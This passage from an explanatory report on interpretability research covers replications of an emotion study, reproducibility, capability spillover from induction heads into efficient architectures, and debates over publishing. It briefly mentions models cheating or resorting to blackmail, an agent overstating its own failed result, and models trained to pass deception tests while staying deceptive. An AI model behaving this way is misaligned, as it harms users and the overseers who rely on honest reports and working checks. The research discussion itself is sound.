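|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because van der Ben and colleagues report the best layer for each combination, while Hollowell chose his layer in advance, and the two studies used different sets of human ratings. Still, valence clearly appears in all three open models. Arousal is less certain, and in the smaller models the result depended heavily on who wrote the stories.

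Hollowell's result for arousal was almost identical to Anthropic's (0.67 against 0.66), but he doesn't count it as replicated. He had decided that a dimension should also match human ratings with smaller sets of emotions and at other depths in the network. Valence did, but arousal matched them only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers.

For comparison, he also tested the numbers that Gemma assigns to each word before any layer processes it. Even these had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence. Much of the pattern therefore seems to come from the meanings of individual words, and less from anything the model works out while reading a story.

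Neither study tested Anthropic's most important claims, which were that strengthening certain emotions in Claude made it more likely to cheat on tasks or resort to blackmail. Hollowell used a base model, which has no assistant character that could misbehave, and left these experiments for later work. So far the replications support the claim that language models organise emotions much as people do, but they provide little evidence about whether those emotions affect behaviour.

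Researchers will probably attempt more replications, because replication is getting easier. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Zach Goldfine's draft replication of the emotion study on six open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. He wrote a free tool that lets a user ask a coding agent to replicate a paper on a laptop and submit the result. Someone should check these submissions, because agents can misjudge their own results. In one project that Bai and colleagues examined, an agent claimed strong support for the GPT-2 name circuit even though its own circuit scored −4.2%, meaning that on average it slightly preferred the wrong name.

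### When a replication fails

If Hollowell had found no trace of valence in Gemma 2 27B, Anthropic's claim about Claude could still have been true. Gemma has a different developer and design, and it wasn't trained as an assistant. Hollowell notes that because the models differ in all three ways, he can't say which explains any difference in the results.

A replication may also fail because of the test used. With Apertus's stories, valence was strong in the first half of Gemma-4-E4B but almost vanished soon after. A team that looked only two-thirds of the way through the model, as Anthropic had in Claude, might well have reported a failure. Small differences in implementation can matter as much. Hollowell cites work by Jeong in which these differences reduced agreement between studies to nearly zero. Published instructions can also contain mistakes, such as the wrong starting range in Anthropic's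 SAE recipe.

A model may have an ability that it shows only after extra training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training let models detect injected concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy. An open model that fails the introspection test may just lack that training.

This makes claims about closed models hard to refute from outside, and it risks excusing every failed replication. A reasonable rule is to judge each failure by what the original paper claimed. If it claimed only that Claude has some property, a failure on Llama is weak evidence against it. If it presented the finding as likely to hold for language models in general, as Hollowell says Anthropic's emotion study did for its broad results, each failure on a capable open model counts against that generalization. Several failures in a row by different teams using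 carefully matched methods would be good reason to doubt it. The original finding might still be true of Claude, but it would matter much less.

Successes have limits too. Finding Haiku's two-step Dallas route in small open models doesn't rule out an error in the measurements on Haiku.

### Comparing labs with nonprofits

No published study seems to compare how often results from labs and nonprofits can be reproduced. There also seems to be no count, across both groups, of how many interpretability papers each organisation publishes and how many come with code. Such a count would be a useful start, but it wouldn't distinguish code kept secret deliberately from code left unreleased because of the effort involved. Nanda has said that for the first Gemma Scope, his team at DeepMind couldn't release the data and didn't go to the effort of releasing the code.

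A fair comparison of reproducibility would have to control for differences between the groups. Labs often study larger models, whose behaviour is harder to explain. Nonprofits and universities mostly study open models, where others can find their mistakes, so they may have more known failures only because more people have checked. The comparison would also have to control for publication year, because old code stops working as software changes, and for the type of claim, because it is easier to confirm that a feature exists than to confirm what it does. Many papers, such as the joint review of circuit tracing, also have authors from both groups.

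The researchers would need to draw papers at random and hide the authors' affiliations from the people doing the checks. They should decide in advance how close a reproduced number must be to the published one, and record separately whether the conclusion held. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the failure rate was 37% on the first measure and 3% on the second, so a comparison that reported only one of them could be very misleading.

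Comparing the two groups would also take far more than ten papers. If 25% of one group's results and 45% of the other's failed to reproduce, a study would need about 85 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At 3.35 hours each, checking 170 papers by hand would take roughly 570 hours, which a small team could manage in a few months.

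Papers on closed models would be the hardest to classify. It would be best to report them as a separate group, "could not be checked", and to publish the size of that group next to the failure rates. Leaving them out would mean judging labs only on their most open work, and counting them as failures would be unfair because many are probably right.

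## From induction heads to new architectures: a test of capabilities spillover

The best-documented case of capabilities spillover from interpretability began in March 2022, when Anthropic published a study of how language models pick up patterns from their prompts. By the end of the year, university researchers had used tasks from the study to design an alternative to attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. The alternative needs less computation, and related designs are now used in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

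The order of events doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. Evidence of a contribution can have three strengths:

- A citation shows that the designers knew about the interpretability work.
- A stated design motive shows that, by their own account, it influenced what they built.
- A counterfactual gain is an improvement that would not otherwise have come soon. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the best available sign is whether other people already had the same idea.

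### What an induction head does

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text, so if A was followed by B and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next word. For example, once a story has mentioned "Mrs Tansley", the head makes "Tansley" more likely after the next "Mrs". Induction heads also work on random sequences that the model has never seen, so they don't rely on memorised phrases.

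The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer gives each word information about the word before it. "Tansley" now carries a record that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head looks for a word with that record, finds "Tansley" and raises its score.

Anthropic found induction heads in very small models in 2021. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether these heads explain in-context learning more generally. They defined in-context learning as predicting later words in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. If the loss falls from 3.0 on the 50th token to 2.6 on the 500th, the score is −0.4.

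"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with at least two layers, most of the in-context learning appeared during a short period early in training, when the induction heads also formed. When a change to the network's design shifted the timing of one, the timing of the other shifted too. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of the heads also handled looser patterns, in which the later token only resembled the earlier one.

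Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect. It was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. Later work supports part of the claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial prediction task when researchers switched off all induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance, so it probably had another way to do part of the task. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

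In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. A developer might use such a result to plan training, but it comes from a minimal task and a modified transformer.

Anyone could use the 2022 finding without Anthropic's models or code. It can be turned into a test by generating a random sequence, repeating the start of a pattern that appeared earlier in it, and checking whether a network completes the pattern.

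### H3: a layer designed to pass the test

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, did this to find out why state space models (SSMs) were worse at language than transformers. Most of them worked at Stanford and one at the University at Buffalo. An SSM reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, called the state:

new state = A × old state + B × current input

output = C × new state

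An SSM's state has a fixed size, so processing each new word takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. Attention compares each new word with every earlier word, so the computation per word grows with the text. The disadvantage of an SSM is that its state may no longer contain the earlier word it needs.

Fu and colleagues tested small two-layer models on two tasks. Citing Anthropic's paper, they wrote that these tasks had been "proposed as a mechanistic basis for in-context learning in Transformers". In the induction task, a model must recall what followed a special token. In associative recall, it sees several pairs, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and must give the partner of one of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing SSMs, and H3 was the new layer.

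| Layer type | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the text. They built H3 to supply both. Like attention, H3 turns each input into a query Q, a key K and a value V, and it then computes

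output = Q · memory(shift(K) · V)

Both "shift" and "memory" are simple SSMs. Suppose that the input is "a 3 b 7 a":

1. The shift moves every key one place later, so the key for "a" arrives together with the value for "3".
2. Multiplying the two ties them together, and the memory stores the result.
3. At the last "a", the query matches the stored key, and the layer returns "3".

The shift does roughly the same job as the first of the two heads in Anthropic's circuit, which gives each word information about the one before it. The influence is therefore more specific than a general wish to imitate attention.

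The new layer also helped models predict real text, as measured by perplexity, where lower is better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, the transformer scored 20.6, H3 21.0, Gated State Spaces 24.0 and S4D 24.9. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with a score of 19.6.

The hybrid result is weaker evidence for the interpretability-inspired part than it looks. Fu and colleagues also added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, which had almost completely failed the induction task on its own. With them, it scored 19.8, and H3's lead over it shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. The two attention layers could presumably do the recall themselves, so a layer designed for recall added little.

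Fu and colleagues say that Anthropic's paper helped motivate H3's design, but it was not their only source. They cite a 2016 paper for associative recall and say that the layer's form was loosely inspired by linear attention, an earlier way to reduce the computation attention requires. They also wrote software that runs SSMs faster on graphics processors, and that work did not draw on interpretability.

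### What n log n saves

Attention compares every pair of tokens, so for n tokens its cost grows with n². The SSMs in H3 use the fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut for this type of calculation, and their cost grows with n log n. For an input of 32,768 tokens, or 2¹⁵:

- n² = 32,768 × 32,768 = 1,073,741,824
- n log₂ n = 32,768 × 15 = 491,520

The first number is about 2,185 times as large as the second. A real model gains much less. Both kinds of layer also have to multiply each token's activations by tables of weights, at a cost that grows with d²n, where d is the layer's width. With d = 2,048, and still ignoring constants, the whole attention layer costs about 17 times as much as the H3 layer:

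(d²n + dn²) / (d²n + dn log₂ n) = (2,048 + 32,768) / (2,048 + 15) ≈ 17

Engineers have heavily optimised attention for graphics processors, which reduces the advantage further. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) measured the speed of Hyena, a successor to H3 with the same n log n growth. Hyena was slower than a highly optimised version of attention below about 4,000 tokens, twice as fast at about 8,000 and 100 times as fast at about 64,000.

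SSMs were already efficient when they were bad at language, so their efficiency doesn't come from interpretability. The induction task helped Fu and colleagues find out what the SSM layers couldn't do.

### Hyena's wider set of tests

Poli and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, relied on interpretability more systematically. They chose their test tasks from work on "mechanistic interpretability", citing Olsson and colleagues among others, and used them to identify three properties of attention that seemed to matter. What attention does depends on its input, it can link any two words however far apart they are, and it needs no extra parameters for longer texts. Poli and colleagues then designed a layer with the same properties by alternating two cheap operations:

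next signal = xⁿ · (hⁿ * current signal)

Here hⁿ is a learned filter as long as the text, and * means that the filter mixes information from all earlier positions. The term xⁿ, computed from the input, controls how much of the result is kept at each position. With two repetitions, the layer has the same general form as H3.

The Hyena researchers also made the tests harder. A recall task with only ten possible symbols shows whether a design can recall anything, but longer texts and more symbols separate good designs from mediocre ones. With 30 symbols and about 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2% of questions correctly, while the best of the other attention-free designs reached 2.3%. At a fixed text length, the designs' ranking on the artificial tasks matched their ranking on the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of real text. If that holds generally, developers can use tasks drawn from interpretability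 research to screen designs cheaply before paying for a full training run.

The gain on ordinary text was modest. With 355 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched the perplexity of a GPT-style transformer (9.2 versus 9.1) and used about 18% less computation. Hyena's design motive is stated at least as explicitly as H3's, but the language models Poli and colleagues tested all had fewer than a billion parameters.

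### Mamba and selective memory

Mamba was the most influential design in this line. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, traced the weakness of older SSMs to treating every word in the same way. The solution was to let the model decide, from the word it is reading, how much to remember. In simplified form,

new state = e^(−Δ) × old state + Δ × B × current input

where the model now computes Δ and B afresh for each word. Suppose that a name has to survive 100 filler words. If Δ is 0.001 for each of them, the state keeps e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of what it held. If Δ is always 0.1, it keeps e^(−10), or less than 0.01%. A small fixed Δ would protect the name but would also have recorded it very faintly in the first place. Mamba can use a large Δ for the name and a small one for the filler.

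Gu and Dao say they built this mechanism on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". Selective copying, in which a model repeats some tokens and ignores others, is their variation on a test much older than Anthropic's study. They cite Olsson and colleagues for the induction task. Mamba solved both tasks on texts of more than a million tokens.

The change made the Fourier shortcut unusable, because the shortcut needs the same calculation at every word. Gu and Dao replaced it with an algorithm that makes careful use of a graphics processor's fast memory. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to n. Mamba generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and the 3-billion-parameter version did about as well as transformers twice as large.

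Anthropic's work is still a stated motive for the design, but a weaker one than for H3 or Hyena, because it supplied only one of the two motivating tasks and the speed came from engineering. Gu and Dao also acknowledge that special cases of selection had appeared in earlier work, including a 2020 paper of their own in which Δ varied over time.

### The 2023 reply and the hybrids that followed

In 2023 an online forum post presented H3 as a real-world example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. One researcher replied that people had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that, to the researcher's knowledge, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. The researcher expected the same of most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks, with a few exceptions such as attention.

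This was a reasonable reading at the time, since the largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters and Hyena's language models were smaller still. But designs from this line were later used at larger scale. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, uses a descendant of Hyena. For language, developers mostly chose hybrids, which combine a few attention layers with many layers that need less computation. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Mamba-3* that recent large hybrids match pure transformers at much higher efficiency, citing models from Moonshot AI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Alibaba.

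NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series is a clear example because it uses Mamba layers directly. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* describes an open model with 120 billion parameters that accepts a million tokens of input. The larger Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA reports that it scored 95% on a recall test at a million tokens. But it scored 54% on a test of command-line tasks, where two other open models scored 64% and 67%. NVIDIA attributes the series' high speed to several changes, of which the Mamba layers are only one.

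By 2026, at least one idea from this line of research had lasted in large-scale models. It is harder to tell whether any had reached the best models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their flagship models.

The researcher's doubt about cause and effect has held up better, because each later paper gives interpretability less credit. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) derives the design of Mamba-2 from a mathematical equivalence between state space models (SSMs) and a form of attention. In the Mamba-3 paper, Lahoti and colleagues credit SSM theory for their three main changes. One lets the model track changing information, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones, which Mamba-2 could not do. Lahoti and colleagues still use artificial tasks to find weaknesses, but these tasks don't come mainly from interpretability.

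The influence is fading in one respect, because the part of H3 that most resembled Anthropic's circuit, its shift, is now optional. The shift amounts to a short filter over the last few words, and Mamba kept a filter of this kind. Researchers had thought such a filter essential in recurrent models, but Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-3 can do without it.

NVIDIA says its hybrid models use Mamba layers for efficiency and attention layers for precise recall. The induction task measures recall, so developers still rely on ordinary attention for the ability that H3 and Hyena were meant to provide without it. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studies retrieval in hybrid models as a subject in its own right.

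Some of the strongest hybrids use no Mamba layers. Ai2's *Olmo Hybrid* compares several designs, including one based on Gated DeltaNet, which corrects what its memory already holds under a key instead of just adding to it. The figures below are prediction errors for models with about a billion parameters, so lower is better. In both hybrids, a quarter of the layers use attention.

| Design | Maths | Code | Question answering |
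|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.622 | 0.492 | 0.933 |
| Mamba-2 alone | 0.662 | 0.524 | 0.969 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 0.638 | 0.509 | 0.946 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.914 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the transformer in all three subjects, while the Mamba-2 hybrid lost in all three. The Mamba-2 hybrid had been slightly ahead of the transformer at 600 million parameters, but it lost that lead even over this small range of sizes. Ai2 used Gated DeltaNet in its 7-billion-parameter hybrid. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), the theoretical case for that model is a proof that hybrids can do things that models with only one type of layer can't. The proof comes from the theory of computation and doesn't depend on examining a trained network.

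### Whether the gain would have come anyway

Judging by the dates, similar architectures would probably have appeared without the interpretability research. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber published the idea behind DeltaNet in 2021, before Anthropic's study, though the later gated version also borrowed from Mamba-2. Linear attention dates from 2020, as does Gu and Dao's early version of selection. Researchers were already using associative recall as a test in 2016. They were also combining SSMs with attention before the study, as in the Gated State Spaces hybrid. Developers also had a strong commercial reason to make long texts cheaper to process.

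The best argument on the other side comes from the test scores in the H3 paper. On associative recall, the older task, S4D got 86%, which might have suggested that it needed only a little tuning. On the induction task it got 35.6%, and Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance. Anthropic's work gave a much clearer sign that something was missing, and a reason to believe that it mattered for real language. This could plausibly have saved Fu and colleagues some months of searching. A larger effect is hard to argue for, because someone would probably have noticed soon that SSMs were bad at copying.

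The credits in these papers are also less independent than they appear. Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena, Mamba and Mamba-3 papers, and Daniel Fu worked on both H3 and Hyena. Three mentions of the same inspiration by overlapping teams may reflect one group's way of working more than a general dependence on interpretability. The overlap does make the stated motives more credible, since the same people kept returning to these tests when they were useful.

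### Attention sinks

Other efficiency gains have come from researchers who looked inside models themselves. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, investigated why chatbots break down in very long conversations. A developer might save memory by keeping only the most recent words, but output quality collapsed as soon as the conversation's first few words were dropped, even when those words didn't matter.

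The researchers examined the models' attention patterns and found that many heads gave a large share of their attention to the very first tokens, whatever these were. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

where s is each token's relevance score. A head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere, and it learns to use the opening tokens as a "sink". Suppose that the sink scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, each of the others gets a weight of 1/158, or 0.6%. Without the sink, each gets 10%, almost 16 times as much, and the head's output changes completely.

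The fix was to keep the first four tokens along with the recent ones. Models then stayed fluent over millions of tokens, though they still couldn't use anything dropped from the middle. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a related feature. Each attention head adds a learned number to the denominator of its softmax, which in effect lets the head attend to nothing. OpenAI compares this to attention sinks and "off-by-one" attention.

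The case for a stated design motive is very strong here, because the finding about the models' internals led directly to the fix. A counterfactual gain is doubtful, because the programmer Evan Miller had proposed off-by-one attention, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator, in a blog post about two months earlier. He was addressing a different problem but had noticed the same flaw in the formula.

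### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads are more closely related to induction heads. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), from five universities, described them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text, asked a model about it and looked for heads that focused on each word as the model copied it. Fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. When they switched those heads off, the model made up answers, while switching off other heads at random did little harm.

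This suggested a way to shrink the cache, the memory in which a transformer stores information about every earlier token. If only some heads need the distant text, the others can forget it. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), a group led from MIT, gave each head an adjustable mixture of two outputs:

output = α × (attention to everything) + (1 − α) × (attention to the sink and recent tokens)

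They trained α for each head on texts with hidden passwords, with a penalty that pushed α towards zero unless the head needed distant text. Heads that kept a high α retained their full cache. Suppose half the heads keep all 32,768 tokens and the others keep 320. The average is 16,544 tokens per head, so the cache shrinks by almost half. In practice, the method reduced memory use by up to 2.55 times for older models and 1.67 times for newer ones, whose heads already share part of the cache.

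DuoAttention is another design with a stated motive from interpretability research, and again it is hard to show that the gain depended on that research. In 2023, FastGen had already given different heads different caches according to their attention patterns. The general idea is still in use. *HydraHead* (2026) bases a hybrid of attention types on differences in what individual heads do.

Research on attention sinks and retrieval heads was meant to make models more efficient, and most of the researchers worked at universities, so neither is quite spillover as critics usually mean it. A safety team would not have prevented this research by keeping its own papers private, although the study of retrieval heads built on earlier work on induction heads.

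### Features as a training signal

Interpretability can also affect training directly. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire researchers tried to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. They trained probes to estimate from the model's activations whether it was making something up. During further training, they used these estimates to reward the model for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims. The resulting system was 58% less likely to make false claims, and its scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

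This method depends more directly on interpretability than those in the architecture papers, because the probes supply the reward. But a developer could get a similar signal by paying for another model to check each claim, so the probes may mainly save money. A single result on a 12-billion-parameter model also doesn't show that the method will work at larger scale. It is debatable whether this counts as spillover, because fewer false claims make a model both safer and more useful.

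### How the cases compare

The table places each case on the scale and shows who did the interpretability work it used.

| Case | Source of the interpretability | Strength of evidence | Release that mattered beyond the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Anthropic, a lab | Stated design motive | None from Anthropic |
| Hyena | Mainly Anthropic and other published work | Stated design motive | H3's software, from Stanford |
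| Mamba | Anthropic | Stated design motive, among several | None from Anthropic |
| Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 | Indirect, through Mamba | Citation at most | Mamba's code |
| Nemotron 3 and Olmo Hybrid | Indirect | Citation at most | Code for the cheaper layers |
| Attention sinks | A university group with industry partners | Stated design motive | Open weights from several developers, including Meta and EleutherAI |
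| Retrieval heads and DuoAttention | Universities | Stated design motive | Open weights |
| Features as rewards | Goodfire, a company | Stated design motive | Gemma's weights, from Google |

None of these cases is clearly a counterfactual gain. A gain inside a company that doesn't publish its methods would not appear in the table, so there could be more spillover than the table shows.

Anthropic's write-up was enough for its work on induction heads to influence H3. Code mattered more once the research had become ordinary engineering. Poli and colleagues ran Hyena with fast routines from the H3 project, and Gu and Dao published Mamba's code and trained models, which made it much easier for others to try the new layers. Nonprofits contributed mostly data and models for comparison. H3 and Hyena were both trained on the Pile, and Gu and Dao compared Mamba with EleutherAI's Pythia models. Work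 on attention sinks, retrieval heads and feature rewards depended on the weights of open models, most of which companies had published for reasons largely unrelated to interpretability.

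## Whether to publish: the arguments and the secrecy policies

None of the spillover cases is clearly a counterfactual gain, but in April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, and Lawrence Chan, who had led Redwood's write-up of causal scrubbing, gave a reason to be less confident that publishing is safe. A commenter under *Interpretability externalities case study*, apparently Chan, wrote that worries on Twitter about H3 had started their discussion, but didn't think H3 itself should change anyone's mind much in either direction.

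### Why a harmless record may not be reassuring

Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability could speed up capabilities progress. Researchers who try to make a network more interpretable might find a better design by accident. Their findings might give somebody else an idea, as happened with the H3 architecture. Their tools might also help developers debug models, which would shorten each round of trial and error. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable.

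Their central argument is that interpretability research may have led to few capability gains up to 2023 only because its tools were too weak to be useful for anything. A tool that shows how a model reaches its answers could help one person find deception and another find wasted computation. They therefore thought that the better a tool is for alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), the more it will probably help capabilities too.

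Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher in the discussion, held a stronger version of this view. He thought alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that works about as well as GPT-2. Developers arrived at today's designs largely by guesswork, so anyone who understood models that well could probably improve the designs considerably.

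The argument is plausible but hard to test, because it explains away the absence of harm. It also seems to fit some kinds of interpretability better than others. Stephen Casper, then a researcher at MIT, pointed out that many methods for making networks more readable make them perform worse. OpenAI's inefficient weight-sparse models are a later example. Google's probes for Gemini also fit the argument poorly, since they help catch misuse but reveal little about how to build a better model.

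Publishing interpretability research could become riskier than it has been. A reader of a related post noted that developers have mostly improved models by trying changes and keeping the ones that work. As models become more expensive, so does each trial, and developers may start looking to interpretability for ideas they used to get by tinkering.

### Differential publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan recommended differential publishing, in which researchers choose a separate audience for each finding. The narrowest option is a private document for a few trusted people. The next options are a post on a forum for alignment researchers, a public preprint and a conference paper, each with a wider audience that cares less about alignment on average.

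They thought basic insights into how networks work carried the most risk, since these could change how developers design or train models. Detection methods such as probes seemed safer, and one more example of a known type of circuit seemed very safe. Because nobody can take back a result once it is online, they advised researchers to be cautious by default and to ask someone more senior when in doubt. They told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

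They also warned against generalizing from small successes. A few findings probably account for most of the good and most of the harm, so five minor papers that did no damage are weak evidence that a major one would be harmless.

This makes the proposal depend on recognising the major findings in advance, which is difficult. A reviewer in early 2022 might well have seen that induction heads were important, but it would have taken unusual foresight to predict that people working on state space models would base a test for a new layer on them. One commenter on the proposal thought that researchers would often learn which insights had helped capabilities only years after publishing them.

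Hobbhahn and Chan gave another reason to withhold some tools, unrelated to spillover. If researchers publish every test for deception, a developer might train a model until it passes them all, and the model could still be deceptive in ways the tests don't cover. They suggested keeping some tests in reserve. A lab that did this would lose marks for openness on the release checklist, even though its safety claims would be more reliable.

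In favor of publishing, they thought that solving alignment would take many people, who can't easily build on each other's work if it is private. Published papers also help newcomers find jobs and attract academics to the field. People tend to check their work more carefully when they expect outsiders to read it.

### A community closed to the outside

Nate Soares, then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supported interpretability research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He considered the field's growth important and thought secrecy would slow it. But if interpretability ever became good enough to matter, he expected researchers to discover major capability improvements before they had made AI safe. He thought they would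 need to make their research private before that happened.

He preferred a network across many organisations, whose members would share everything with each other and promise not to use it to build more capable AI. He recognised that secrecy has real drawbacks and left the trade-off to researchers. He also thought that anyone who wanted more secrecy should start with capabilities research, whose open publication worried him much more.

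Deciding whom to let into the network is difficult. Interpretability tools make advanced AI safer only if the companies that build it use them, but those companies also have the strongest motive to use the tools for other purposes. Excluding them would keep the network's findings from reaching the most important models, while admitting them would mean relying on promises that outsiders couldn't check.

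A reader of Soares's post raised another objection. If cautious researchers withhold their results and incautious ones don't, the fastest progress may come from teams that like sharing and believe more capable AI will turn out safe by itself.

James Payor, a commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, went further than Soares. He admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, because it had inspired architecture research such as Hyena. He suggested recruiting people through workshops with invited guests. Another commenter replied that great public work can draw many researchers into interpretability, which could be an enormous benefit.

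Organisations had no established way to exchange sensitive results with each other, and Bushnaq's main concern was that they build one before they needed it. This might involve vetting and nondisclosure agreements, or at least agreements based on honour. If researchers waited for a dangerous discovery, they would lose time setting up these arrangements when time mattered most.

This proposal is more modest than closing the field, since researchers could set up a secure channel and rarely use it. It would still take effort, perhaps for a danger that never arises. Some commenters also feared that secrecy would make outsiders suspicious of the field and put off newcomers, though this concern applies more to doing research in secret than to having a channel ready for it.

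### Publishing, and choosing what to study

Neel Nanda wanted researchers to publish almost all of their interpretability work and make it easy for others to build on. He worried that some work could directly help capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example. But he thought the indirect effects of a growing field were too hard to trace usefully, and that trying to trace them would paralyse people.

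Nanda cared more about which projects researchers choose. He hoped the field would reward people for understanding models correctly, and said he would be sad if status came from improving models. He thought that if publishing a result would do harm, the researchers should usually have worked on something else.

Casper agreed that work too risky to publish is often better not done. Not doing it also leaves nothing to leak. He added that anyone who does take on such work should be someone who won't profit from it, which would rule out many employees of AI companies. But the advice to avoid such work assumes that researchers can find safer projects that are just as useful. If Hobbhahn and Chan are right that the best alignment tools will also help capabilities, avoiding every risky project would mean giving them up.

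Superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons, was a hard case for everyone. Hobbhahn and Chan imagined that a breakthrough in understanding it might make transformers ten times cheaper to run. They added in a footnote that the danger depended on the type of solution, since a method that merely separates features would be less useful to developers than a deep insight into transformers. Nanda thought the problem was important enough to justify the risk. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the main attempt since then, only separate features and don't seem to have produced savings near that scale.

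The most practical argument against secrecy came from a commenter called 1a3orn, who replied to Soares that interpretability is partly a set of tools, and that tools improve because many people use them, complain about them and fix them. In 1a3orn's view, people who favour closed research tend to imagine that interpretability will succeed through one great insight, which a small group could find and keep. The commenter compared the way interpretability tools improve to the development of cars and of PyTorch, a free software library for machine learning. Twenty changes that each make a tool 10% better would together make it 6.7 times as good (1.1²⁰).

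The commenter accepted that this would probably help capabilities. In five years, they would rather have AI six months further ahead, with libraries that let everyone look inside their models, than slower progress and no such libraries.

Circuit tracing gives this argument some support. After Anthropic helped release a public version, four teams compared eleven types of transcoder, which would have been a lot of work for one group. However, better tools for examining parts of a model don't guarantee an understanding of the whole. One person in the 2023 discussion objected that developers could build a very powerful system from well-understood components without understanding the whole system.

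People also disagree about whether improved capabilities should count as a harm. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford's website, argues that the study of attention sinks and similar patterns "has led to numerous fundamental improvements" and presents this as a reason to value interpretability. It urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Hobbhahn and Chan would count many of the same improvements as possible harms.

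### A decision rule with invented numbers

A simple rule can show where these disagreements matter. Publish a finding if

n × w > p × m × F

Both sides are in researcher-months. The left side is the safety benefit, where n is the number of extra researchers who take up the work because it is public and w is the number of useful months each contributes. The right side is the harm from faster capabilities, where p is the probability that the paper speeds up AI development and m is the number of months by which it would then bring dangerous AI closer. F is the number of safety researchers in the field, each of whom would lose m months of preparation.

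The following numbers are invented. Suppose that publishing attracts 10 researchers who each contribute 12 useful months, a benefit of 120 researcher-months. The field has 200 researchers. An ordinary finding has a 10% chance of bringing dangerous AI one month closer, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 1 × 200 = 20 researcher-months. A foundational finding has a 20% chance of bringing it six months closer, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 6 × 200 = 240 researcher-months.

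Suppose also that sharing the result privately keeps 30% of the benefit and causes 10% of the harm, since private documents sometimes leak. The table gives the benefit minus the harm for each choice.

| Invented case | Publish widely | Share with a trusted few | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finding | +100 | +34 | 0 |
| Foundational finding | −120 | +12 | 0 |

With these numbers, differential publishing gives the right answer in both cases. Wide publication stops being worthwhile when the expected speed-up, p × m, exceeds 120 / 200 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days, and nobody can estimate a paper's effect that precisely.

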